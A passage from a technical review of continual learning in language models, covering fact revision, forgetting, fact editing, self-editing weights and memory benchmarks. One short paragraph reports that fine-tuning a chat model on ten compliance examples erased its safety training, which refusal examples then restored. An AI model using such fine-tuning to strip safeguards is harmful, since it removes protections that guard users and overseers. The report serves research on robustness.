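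### Keeping, replacing and adding facts

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, distinguished three goals for further training. They continued pretraining T5, a model with 737 million weights, on about 220,000 recent news articles, then tested it on sentences with a missing word or phrase.

| Kind of fact | Example | What the model should do | Test sentences |
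|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting | Barack Obama's birthplace | Keep it | 17,474 |
| Outdated | Cristiano Ronaldo's football club, after his 2021 transfer | Replace it | 924 |
| New | The winner of the 2020 US election | Add it | 797, plus 11,177 easier ones |

Jang and colleagues point out that joint training is not necessarily ideal here. The original web text was about 750 times as large as the news collection, so a model trained on a shuffled mixture of the two may learn the outdated answer, as the network trained on 1,000 old pickup labels and 100 new ones did.

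They summarize the results in one ratio:

FUAR = points lost on lasting facts / (points gained on outdated facts + points gained on new facts)

A model that loses 5 points on lasting facts and gains 4 on outdated facts and 6 on new ones scores 0.5, where lower is better. A model that loses the same 5 points, gains 10 on new facts and updates none of the outdated ones gets the same score, so the ratio alone doesn't show whether a model has revised any outdated facts.

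Methods that added parameters did best in most of Jang and colleagues' experiments, but they used more memory. Showing the model the same articles repeatedly was a major cause of forgetting. *Carpe Diem* (2023), a later benchmark, found that with continued pretraining, models both forgot lasting facts and failed to drop outdated ones. One of its examples is "Donald Trump is the president of the US", which became outdated in 2021. It became correct again in 2025, so a model trained throughout that period would have needed to revert to it.

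### Facts that survive but do not come out

Some of this forgetting is less serious than it looks. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a model first trained on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then learned to answer questions about them. When it next trained on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

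Zheng and colleagues then retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. One invented person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so this retraining could not have taught the model the answers in the test. Accuracy returned to almost 100% for the copy from step 150 and to 96% for the copy from the end of the second task. This is stronger evidence that the original knowledge had survived than the probes on image networks provide, because those probes could have learned the old categories afresh from their training images.

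Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply what it knows to the task. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the original question training, which suggests that these steps undid that training. Freezing the lowest layers raised final accuracy from 11% to 44%, while the other methods without stored data reached at most 22%. In Ramasesh and colleagues' image networks, by contrast, the highest layers mattered most.

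The same thing can happen to safety training. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples designed to make it obey every instruction reduced its score on a safety test from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten examples of refusals then restored the score to about 99%.

### Why old facts can collapse and return

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how new facts can hide old ones. They also used invented biographies, but divided the possible answers, such as cities, into two halves. The model learned one group of people with answers from the first half and another with answers from the second. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from the second half. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered without more training on that group, and then slowly declined.

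Questions about where people come from use similar wording, so the model represents them similarly. In a simplified model, let α be the part of the representation that all questions share. To a first approximation, training then moves the internal state for every old question by

change in state = −α × average error on the new facts

The feature-overlap formula applies here too, with the same overlap for every pair. All the new answers come from one half, so their errors are aligned and the states move together.

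Suppose that for one old question, "Boston" scores 8, another first-half city scores 5 and a second-half city scores 6. If training adds 3 to the score of every second-half city, the second-half city rises to 9 and the model answers wrongly. The model still stores the fact, because Boston still scores higher than the other first-half city. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

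The recovery depends on a normalization step, which keeps the overall size of the internal state fixed, so a large common shift leaves less room for the details that distinguish one person from another. The shift helps at first, but once the model has learned the new people individually, it needs those details, and training reverses the shift.

The same collapse appeared in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. Recall of the old facts recovered when the new facts were about invented people with random attributes, but not when they linked real products to manufacturers. The common shift presumably stayed useful in the second case because the kind of product gives a clue to the kind of manufacturer. In both cases, removing the single strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts but reduced recall of the new ones. Palit and colleagues tested only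 one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts differed in other ways too.

An outdated answer hidden in this way could also come back during unrelated training, as the removed image categories did with DER++.

### Three ways to measure the same loss

How much a language model seems to forget also depends on where researchers measure it. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models to classify texts in a series of stages and measured forgetting in three ways. Forgetting appeared severe at the model's own output layer, but almost absent when they used a new probe on its internal features. They also measured how well the features still clustered by category, without using a trained classifier, and found a moderate loss.

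They also froze everything except the output layer and retrained that layer. Joint training reached 96.4% on the same tasks.

| Method used during the stages | Accuracy as trained | After retraining the output layer | Share of the gap to joint training recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.1% | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| LAMOL_KD | 40.6% | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| PCLL | 41.6% | 94.5% | 96.6% |
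| L2KD | 40.7% | 95.6% | 98.5% |

The last three methods use replay or distillation, which trains a model to match another model's outputs. Most of their errors came from a mismatch between the features and the output layer. Ordinary fine-tuning also damaged the features. On a task of identifying relations between people, places and organizations, it still scored about 44 points below joint training after the output layer was retrained.

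These figures are upper estimates, because the researchers could adapt the output layer to each task just before testing on that task. In a more realistic version, they retrained the output layer once, using about one stored example per category, which raised accuracy by 23.8 points on average for Llama-3.2-1B.

The clustering measure also showed a drawback of LoRA's low-rank updates. On customer questions to a bank, LoRA reduced the separation of old categories by 1.9 points, compared with 3.7 for full fine-tuning, but it improved the separation of new categories by only 2.7 points, compared with 6.1. Part of LoRA's stability therefore came from learning less. Kim and colleagues could not have seen this from the output layer, where forgetting exceeded 82 points with both methods.

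### Learning from the model's own answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers written by someone else. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. Researchers call training on the model's own current answers "on-policy". In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-weight model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Reinforcement learning left the model's earlier abilities nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but degraded those abilities much more.

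Their explanation relies on the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

KL(P, Q) = sum over answers of P(answer) × ln[P(answer) / Q(answer)]

Suppose a model gives one correct answer a probability of 30%, a second correct answer 10% and a wrong answer 60%. If training only removes the wrong answer and keeps the ratio between the correct ones, their probabilities rise to 75% and 25%. The divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is ln 2.5, or 0.92. If the written examples always use the second answer, supervised fine-tuning pushes that answer's probability towards 100%. The resulting model is also always right, but its divergence from the original approaches ln 10, or 2.30.

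Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward reaches the solution with the smallest such divergence. To test whether divergence predicts forgetting, they trained a small network on digits and clothing, then only on digits. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit, so many solutions were correct. Divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Changes in the weights explained at most 58%, even when weighted by Fisher information, as in EWC. In the language models, divergence explained 71%.

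Two further experiments helped to isolate the cause. In the first, the researchers calculated the digit labels that would change the network's probabilities least. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning is not essential for limiting forgetting. The second experiment compared four training objectives on science questions. The two that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting than the two that used outside answers, whether or not training also penalized wrong answers.

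The proof minimizes the divergence of the new model from the old one, but the best predictor in the experiments was the divergence of the old model from the new one. This mismatch weakens the link between the proof and the experiments, though the divergence used in the proof still explained 93% of the variation in the digit experiment.

### How much of the difference is tuning?

Later studies question whether on-policy training is the main reason for the difference. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found that supervised fine-tuning often causes forgetting because researchers choose its settings only by performance on the new task. In one tool-use test, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered performance on the new task by 1.0 percentage point but preserved 9.3 points more of the model's earlier abilities.

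The experiments compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, an on-policy method. In self-distillation, the model writes an answer, and a slowly updated copy of the model that can also see a reference answer supplies the target probabilities for each token. Both methods used the settings with the highest sum of new and old performance.

| New task | Method | Gain on the new task | Loss on earlier abilities |
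|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Supervised fine-tuning | 34.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Science | Self-distillation | 37.0 points | 3.2 points |
| Tool use | Supervised fine-tuning | 28.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Tool use | Self-distillation | 28.5 points | 2.1 points |
| US bar exam | Supervised fine-tuning | 23.3 points | 9.9 points |
| US bar exam | Self-distillation | 26.7 points | 5.4 points |

Self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning were close on the first two tasks, but self-distillation was clearly better on the bar exam. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most three points there, self-distillation gained 18.5 points and supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3.

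*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied the source of the answers and the learning rate separately, and found that the learning rate determined how much the models forgot. But poor tuning may not fully explain Shenfeld and colleagues' results, since they had also tried dozens of settings and compared each method's best trade-offs.

Training on the model's own answers does not guarantee a small change either. According to *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), self-distillation can move a model further than necessary because the target probabilities come from the teacher. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two runs drifted almost equally far by another measure, but one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other kept 95%. The safest conclusion is that gentle updates reduce forgetting and that on-policy training is one way to make updates gentle.

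Learning a changed fact requires a minimum amount of change in the model. If a model gives the new answer a probability of 0.1%, making that answer certain requires a divergence of at least ln 1,000, or about 6.9, from the original model. Reinforcement learning would also need about 1,000 attempts, on average, to produce the new answer once and reward it, whereas supervised examples provide it immediately. These experiments do not test whether training can confine such a large change to the affected questions. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), a theoretical study of the same contrast, leaves changing rules to future work.

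*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the model's own outputs as replay examples. In the hardest test, a replay budget of 10% reduced the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks from 13.9 points to 0.7. However, these outputs can go out of date, as stored labels can.

### Updating a few memory slots

Another approach limits which weights can change. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one of a model's 22 feed-forward layers with a memory of a million slots. For each token, the layer runs four searches, each of which retrieves 32 slots, and combines their contents. An update can then change a few slots without changing the rest of the model.

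Training every slot that a new fact uses still causes severe forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The method therefore gives each slot a score:

score = share of current lookups × ln[ / (background batches that use the slot + 1)]

Suppose there are 1,000 background batches of ordinary text. One slot accounts for 2% of the current lookups, but 999 of the background batches also use it, so its score is 0.00002. Another accounts for 0.5%, but only nine background batches use it, so its score is 0.023. The method trains the second slot and leaves the first unchanged.

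Lin and colleagues taught models 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then tested the models on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions. Scores fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates, which changed 500 slots at a time. The methods used different optimizers in this comparison, but sparse updates also caused less forgetting when all methods used the same one. They also caused less forgetting across a range of learning rates, which is important given the results of Joshi and colleagues.

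The original method needs a model pretrained with a memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to existing models and again reports little forgetting.

Lin and colleagues tested adding facts, not replacing them. A statement of a revised fact might well use the same slots as the old version, since the subject is the same, and training would then overwrite the old answer. But the score keeps training from changing slots that ordinary text uses often, which could include the outdated fact's slots if that fact is very common.

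### Memory that changes at several speeds

In a standard language model, the attention layers respond afresh to every text, while the weights of the feed-forward layers stay fixed after training. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding update rates between these two extremes. It describes a model and its training algorithm as a set of learning problems nested inside one another, each with its own data and update rate.

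Behrouz and colleagues' model, Hope, has a chain of memory blocks. Some update often and adapt quickly, while others update rarely and hold knowledge for longer. If a fast block loses something, a slower one may still have it, so the model can partly recover it. They tested Hope on learning new languages, class-incremental learning and answering questions about new documents, and describe the results as promising.

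*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), a later paper on the same approach, is more reserved. It argues that Hope's transfer of knowledge to slower blocks postpones forgetting but is not enough for robust continual learning. The transfer strengthens only what the model happens to retrieve, and it frees no capacity because it does not compress the knowledge. The paper proposes a separate consolidation phase, analogous to sleep.

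If blocks update at different speeds, a short-lived revision would be easy to reverse because the slow blocks would barely have changed. After a permanent revision, however, the slow blocks could bring back the outdated answer until they had updated too.

### A model that edits its own weights

In all these methods, an algorithm calculates the new weights from gradients. Fan, He and colleagues showed in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) that a language model can also improve itself by writing code that changes its weights directly. They gave Qwen3.5 27B its graded answers to practice math problems, access to its weights and internal activity, and a limited number of test runs. They blocked all gradient calculations.

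The model found that many of its answers ran out of tokens before reaching a conclusion. In one session it compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers and weakened the difference between them by 5% in one layer. This raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. In a later session it added 0.5 to a timing parameter in every layer of one type, and accuracy reached 63.8%. The model submitted an edit in three of the eight sessions in that series and withdrew in the other five.

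Smaller models from the same family failed. The 2B model made no edit, while the 4B and 9B models added random noise to their weights, which left them unable to solve the problems. The 27B model could also partly repair a damaged copy of itself. The researchers filled eight rows of one of the copy's weight matrices with noise, which reduced its accuracy from 58.5% to zero. The original model found the faulty matrix and limited its extreme values, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%.

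Neither kind of edit taught the model a fact. The model improved largely because it finished more answers, and a mathematics test does not measure whether its other knowledge stayed intact. The edits are at least easy to inspect and undo, because each is a short program. Subtracting the added 0.5 restores the old parameters.

Each of Fan and colleagues' sessions started from the original weights, whereas in *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) the edited model writes the next edit. The system keeps an edit only if it passes a test on hidden problems. Improvements therefore accumulate, but so can any damage the test doesn't detect.

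### Editing a single fact

Fact editing aims to change one stored answer without a long training run. In located editing, researchers first look for the layers that produce the answer. They typically disturb the model's internal representation of the subject, then restore it in one place at a time to see where this brings the answer back. They then change a feed-forward matrix in those layers. The matrix works roughly like a lookup table, where a key represents the subject and the question, and a value represents the answer.

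For a table with a single output, the simplest edit is

new weights = old weights + (new value − old value) × key / (key · key)

In the two-weight network at (1, −1), changing the answer for the key (1, 0) from 1 to 0 gives the weights (0, −1). As with the separate weight v earlier, this lowers the output for the overlapping key (1, 1) from 0 to −1. The weights (0, 0) would have given the correct output for both keys. Methods such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit look for safer changes like this one, using a sample of other keys whose outputs the edit should preserve.

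Facts that follow from the edited one pose the opposite problem, because they should change. Suppose Anna moves from Paris to Rome, and an editor updates her city. "Anna's country" has a different key. If the two keys do not overlap, the stored answer remains "France". If they overlap by 0.3, the edit adds 0.3 × (Rome − Paris) to it. This pushes the answer towards "Rome", not "Italy", because the formula does not represent the fact that Rome is in Italy. The model might still get the country right if it first recalls the city and then reasons from it.

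### Which other facts should change?

The right result of an edit is often unclear. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), by Hase and colleagues, compares model editing with belief revision, the philosophical study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. One of the twelve open problems it lists is that developers want to be able to make any edit, although some edits have many unknown consequences. For example, when Anna moves to Rome, the country she lives in clearly changes, but her employer or the language she speaks at home may not.

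Unlike a revision in EvoShift-Bench, an edited fact usually comes with no list of what it affects, so testers must decide which answers should stay the same before they can measure preservation accuracy. Some test facts are also too vague to have a definite answer. Hase and colleagues give the example of a claim used in earlier editing studies, that half of Americans live "paycheck to paycheck".

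Hase and colleagues also question whether language models have beliefs that anyone can edit. That question matters less to an owner who only wants correct answers, but tracing the consequences of a changed fact is still difficult. Fine-tuning on a new fact has the same problem, since a few sentences about Anna's move do not specify everything else that changed. Hase and colleagues propose a partly synthetic test setting to make the evaluation more precise.

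### Many edits, and undoing them

Small side effects can add up. Suppose each of 1,000 edits changes an unrelated stored value by 2% of its length. The combined change is about 63% of the value's length (0.02 × √1,000) if the changes point in random directions, but 20 times its length if they all point the same way. Palit and colleagues' results suggest that the changes can align when the new facts have similar questions and answers.

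Later edits can also undo earlier ones. After the first edit to the two-weight network, the weights are (0, −1). If a second edit restores the output for (1, 1) from −1 to 0, the formula gives weights of (0.5, −0.5). The output for (1, 0), which the first edit had set to 0, then rises to 0.5.

Subtracting a saved copy of the first edit does not restore the correct answers. It gives the weights (1.5, −0.5) and outputs of 1.5 and 1, when the correct answers are 1 and 0, because the second edit had compensated for the first. Restoring the weights from before the first edit would reverse the edit, but it would also remove every later one.

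Researchers have tried to reverse edits using only the edited weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) applied its method after 1,000 edits in batches of 100, and the method generally worked better on smaller models. The paper's examples for Qwen2.5-7B show that reversal can remove an edit without restoring the original answer. After one edit changed a Korean actress's mother tongue to French, reversal brought back "Korean". After another changed the official language of the Timurid Empire from Persian to Portuguese, reversal removed "Portuguese", but the model then answered "English".

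*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) presents a method meant to undo chosen edits and keep the others. The method splits the edited matrix into independent components and shrinks those that appear to carry the unwanted edits. This largely preserved the remaining edits and did not substantially reduce the model's general abilities. The method assumes that different edits occupy separable components, which, according to the paper, should hold only when the number of edits is moderate.

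## Language models that learn through context, retrieval and memory

A language model's answer depends on its weights and on the text it receives, so changing the text can change the answer without retraining. If the road camera's owners used a language model that can process images, they could add "pickups count as trucks" to its instructions, and deleting that sentence would restore the old rule exactly.

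### Storing what a system learns as text

In general terms,

answer = model(weights, stored text, question)

Weight updates change the first input. The systems below leave the weights alone and change the second.

The simplest method is in-context learning, which keeps earlier questions, answers and feedback in the context window, the text a model can process at once. A model can also write notes to a file and read them later. If the stored text is too long to read in full, the system can use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches the text and adds only the most relevant parts to the prompt. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), a test for coding agents, describes a typical RAG system. After each task, the system summarizes the problem, the solution and whether it worked, and converts the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts each new task in the same way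 and puts the closest old summaries at the top of the prompt.

Adding text to a model's context or memory cannot damage its weights, but it can lead it to wrong answers. A note can go out of date, and a search can miss the correction or return both versions with no sign of which is current. Making notes available to too many tasks can also hurt performance. In the code-repair tests of *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), the same stored skill improved or worsened overall performance depending only on which tasks could retrieve it.

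### Rewritten instructions can forget too

Forgetting can also occur when only the prompt changes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From a Prompt to Repertoires*, adapted Qwen3-8B to tool use, then to questions about financial reports, then to biology. One method, GEPA, leaves the weights fixed and uses a language model to rewrite the prompt in response to feedback. During the biology stage, its score on the financial questions fell by 25.1 percentage points. GEPA accepts a new prompt if it does better on the current task, so a rewrite can drop instructions that only earlier tasks need. Averaged over both earlier tasks, GEPA lost 11.8 points, while GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that updates the weights, lost 8.3.

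Liu and colleagues' own method, EFRE, keeps several prompts and selects one for each question. It accepts a rewritten prompt only if the new version retains at least 90% of the old one's score on up to 20 recent examples. EFRE cut the average loss to 1.6 points.

However, that check would hinder concept revision. If three of a prompt's 20 stored examples are pickups still labelled "car", a correct rewrite of the prompt would match only 17 of the 20 labels, or 85%, and EFRE would reject it. EFRE would then try its other prompts and might write a new one, but the old prompt would stay in the collection and could still be selected for a pickup. As in replay, the stored labels need correcting.

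### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents, which are language models that work in steps and use tools, improve with experience. It used six series of related problems, which experts in each field checked. Each series has a hidden pattern that an agent can discover only by working through the problems.

| Domain | Problems | What an agent can learn |
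|---|---|---|
| Radio spectrum monitoring | 90 | Which channels have a transmitter, even when it is silent |
| Software engineering | 19 | Where two projects keep the relevant code and tests |
| Disease forecasting | 20 | How patients' traits relate to survival across five studies of an invented disease |
| Database queries | 40 | How an unfamiliar database names and stores its data |
| Poker | 120 | The fixed strategy of each opponent |
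| Furniture sales forecasting | 12 | Growth rates for different products and cities |

A strong model might score well on these problems without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran every system twice, once with its memory intact and once with a reset after every problem:

gain = reward with memory − reward without memory

To compare different tasks, they divided the average gain by the largest gain possible:

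normalized gain = (average reward with memory − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without)

On the database task, the coding agent Claude Code averaged 0.551 out of 1 with memory and 0.205 without. Its normalized gain was therefore 0.346 / 0.795, or 44%.

### A database that changes halfway

The database contains Amazon product reviews, with abbreviated names and inconsistent formats. Prices of electronics are in cents, for example, while other prices are in dollars. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries before answering each question. A correct answer earns

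reward = 1 − queries used / 15

and a wrong answer earns nothing. An agent that needs six queries scores 0.6, and one that already knows where to look and needs only one scores 0.93.

After question 20, a migration makes some of this knowledge false. In the electronics data, it adds a column of updated prices but leaves the old price column in place. A query that uses the old column still returns a plausible price, so the agent gets no error message. In the musical instruments data, the migration splits review dates into year and month and deletes 30% of the original values. It also replaces a table of product attributes and leaves an incomplete copy under a name ending in "legacy".

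Accounts differ on whether the model is told about this migration. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa said that it is. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), which reuses the task, calls the migration unannounced. Either way, the agent has to work out for itself which facts are still true, and it gets feedback when its answers are wrong.

### Scores

The tests covered Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. "Plain context" in the table means that the whole history stays in the context window. With a notepad, the model updates its own notes at each step. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE maintains a playbook of lessons. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that continue one long conversation and shorten it when necessary.

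| System | Model | Normalized reward | Normalized gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Plain context | Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 19.5% | $49.6 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.3 |
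| Plain context | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% | 16.4% | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad | Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2% | 9.4% | $13.3 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6% | 6.2% | $15.2 |

Normalized reward is zero at GPT-5.4's score without memory, so a negative value means a lower score than that baseline. The best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

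Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. The clearest example is ACE, which cost more than three times as much as plain context with the same model and gained less than half as much. But Mem0 matched plain context's gain with GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better than plain context with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, has somewhat different figures for the same 12 systems, with Mem0 ahead of plain context on gain, 22.4% to 18.9%.

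The database task, where old knowledge becomes false, also has a different winner.

| System | Model | Total reward (maximum 40) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1 | 13.9 |
| Plain context | Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Notepad | Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 17.2 | 12.9 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 13.9 | 8.3 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 7.9 | 2.4 |

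Claude Code's lead over plain context is too large to be noise, but Mem0's could be noise. These totals combine questions from before and after the migration, so a system could lead because it learned the original database faster. The totals also do not separate mistakes caused by outdated knowledge from other mistakes, which a measure of obsolete retention would do.

Asawa and colleagues split the gain into "stability", measured on the first problem after each change, and "plasticity", measured on all the others. On the database task, this split gives very little information about the migration. Stability is measured only on questions 1 and 21, and at question 1 there is nothing to remember, so the stability score depends on one question per run.

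### Why plain context did so well

Asawa's intuition is that extra processing can fill the context with unrelated information, and that a model may be too confident in its existing notes to revise them easily. A full history also keeps the original queries and results, which show where and when the model learned something, so the model can reinterpret them after something changes. A note that "prices are in cents" doesn't record which table it came from or when.

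The tests may also favour plain context because they are short. Each series has at most 120 problems, and Asawa leaves open whether plain context would get worse over hundreds or thousands.

### Overreaction and rigid beliefs

Asawa and colleagues give an example from the furniture task of an agent overreacting, giving one round of feedback more weight than everything it had seen about long-run demand. After a score of 0.945, the agent wrote that it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York. It cut its forecast to about 228 a year, with no growth over five years. After the next score, 0.936, it concluded that it had underestimated the same product. It then forecast that annual sales would grow from 321 to 580 over five years, or about 16% a year.

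They also describe agents that keep incorrect early beliefs about the database despite feedback that their answers are wrong. Their detailed example of poor adaptation, from the disease task, is a little different. In the 15th study, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, 28 of which depended on traits that earlier studies had recorded but this one had not: family history, education and a relevant protein. The agent dismissed these groups in its reasoning as belonging to "a different study schema", submitted the study's overall survival rates for all 28, and received a reward of 0.005. The definitions did come from other studies, so the agent needed its earlier notes, which were still in storage, but it failed to apply them.

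### Results on newer models

The leaderboard had no newer models as of late November 2026, but Liu and colleagues ran the six tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna in their study of prompt rewriting. On average, the model scored 22.2 with plain context, 9.7 with ACE, 29.5 with GEPA and 36.3 with EFRE. On the database task, the scores in the same order were 27, 12, 35 and 42. ACE again did worse than plain context, but GEPA and EFRE did better, so plain context is not always the best choice. These scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's because the agent software was minimal and the model used low reasoning effort. Liu and colleagues also developed EFRE, the method that scored highest.

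Newer models may also make better use of their own notes. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that a persistent notes file improved Claude Fable 5's results in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), an October test of eleven frontier model variants with fixed weights, found that continual learning was still a key challenge.

### OAKS: facts that keep changing

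In some long texts, the correct answer to a question changes as the text goes on. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?*, built the OAKS benchmark from such texts. The benchmark presents each text in chunks of about 2,000 tokens and repeats the same questions after every chunk. One part has 1,200 questions about artificial stories, and the other has 870 multiple-choice questions about 39 novels. On average, the correct answer to a question changes 4.7 times.

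Across 14 models, accuracy averaged 39.4% on the stories and 57.5% on the novels. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on the stories (66.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the novels (76.7%). Questions whose answers changed often were harder. On the stories, average accuracy was 42.2% for the answers that changed least and 33.3% for those that changed most.

Retrieval made little difference on average, but it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the stories from 66.3% to 51.3%, perhaps because many passages about the same character look equally relevant and the search can miss the one with the latest change. Kim and colleagues also tested three memory systems with the older Qwen2.5-7B. All three did worse than simple retrieval overall, though one, MemAgent, did slightly better on the answers that changed most often (29.1% against 27.5%).

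Similar scores can hide opposite problems. The table divides all the moments at which Kim and colleagues asked a question about the stories.

| | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37.8% | 37.5% |
| Wrong at first, but correct before the answer changed again | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Wrong after having been correct | 26.5% | 38.8% |
| Wrong the whole time an answer applied | 30.3% | 15.1% |

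Gemma more often missed a new answer entirely, while GPT-OSS more often found it and then lost it. Averaged over the models in this analysis, 43% of predictions changed even though the correct answer had not. About a quarter of these changes were late corrections, and the rest led to a wrong answer. Some changes may be due to chance rather than new text, because the models generated their answers with some randomness. Letting the models reason before answering helped, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 43.2% to 56.2%, mainly because it missed fewer answers entirely.

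### "RAG or Learning?": new facts that hide old ones

In OAKS, the model only needs the latest answer, but other questions concern the past, and an update should not change their answers. In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) collected dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025 in ten fields, such as company leadership and football transfers. Real facts can revert repeatedly. In their records, for example, the title of world's richest person passed from Elon Musk to Bernard Arnault, Jeff Bezos, Arnault, Musk, Larry Ellison and back to Musk.

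The study compared several ways of updating models whose training data ended in 2023. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Of these methods, only LoRA and the fact-editing method MEMIT change the weights.

| Method | Facts from before 2024 | One recent fact | Facts from several dates | Facts about several subjects and dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46% | 11% | 1% | 2% |
| MEMIT | 25% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
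| LoRA | 35% | 71% | 4% | 10% |
| Simple retrieval | 11% | 80% | 40% | 17% |
| Chronos | 50% | 92% | 64% | 61% |

Simple retrieval was good at single recent facts, but it reduced accuracy on older facts more than either weight update did. The model had not lost the old facts, since its weights had not changed, but the searchable collection contained only facts from 2024 onwards, so a question about the richest person in 2014 retrieved recent holders of the title. GPT-4o's accuracy on older facts fell in the same way, from 61% to 10%.

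Chronos, the researchers' own method, arranges the retrieved facts on a timeline and prompts the model to add relevant events it can recall from before 2024. Without the second step, GPT-4o's accuracy on older facts was 6% instead of 64%.

Chronos ranks facts by

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × e^(−distance in time / τ)

where α sets the balance between meaning and date, and τ how quickly relevance fades. Dates alone can mislead. Suppose the question is who was richest on 20 August 2025. Musk had held the title since 8 June 2024, 438 days earlier, and Ellison took it 21 days later. If τ is 100 days, the time score is 0.01 for Musk's entry and 0.81 for Ellison's, although Musk is the right answer. The model can still get it right from the timeline, but only if Musk's entry is among the facts retrieved.

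MEMIT's result is weak evidence about weight editing, because the edited model did worse on recent facts than the unedited one. LoRA is the fairer comparison. The model fine-tuned with LoRA learned most of the single facts but could rarely combine them.

### ImprintBench and AgentCL

*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a benchmark that covers news events, changes to open-source software and the changing histories of individual users. It tests six abilities: learning new information, updating stale beliefs, resolving indirect references, combining new facts with old ones, noticing when an unmentioned fact matters, and recognizing gaps in knowledge. A system that has stored "Anna moved to Rome" might correctly answer a question about her city but still recommend a restaurant in Paris. Both retrieval and training methods failed systematically across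 these tests, so moving knowledge out of the weights does not by itself ensure that a new fact carries over to related ones, a problem that fact editing also has.

A memory test also needs problems that are related in a known way. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentCL* that most existing tests just put tasks in a row, so it is unclear what an agent should carry over from one to the next. They built controlled sequences in coding, online research and language reasoning, and compared memory designs with a probing method that stores past interactions, insights and skills but filters out unreliable experiences. The designs were hard to tell apart on ordinary sequences, but the controlled ones showed more clearly which helped agents learn. In ordinary sequences and on new tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made performance worse.

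### Compared with updating the weights

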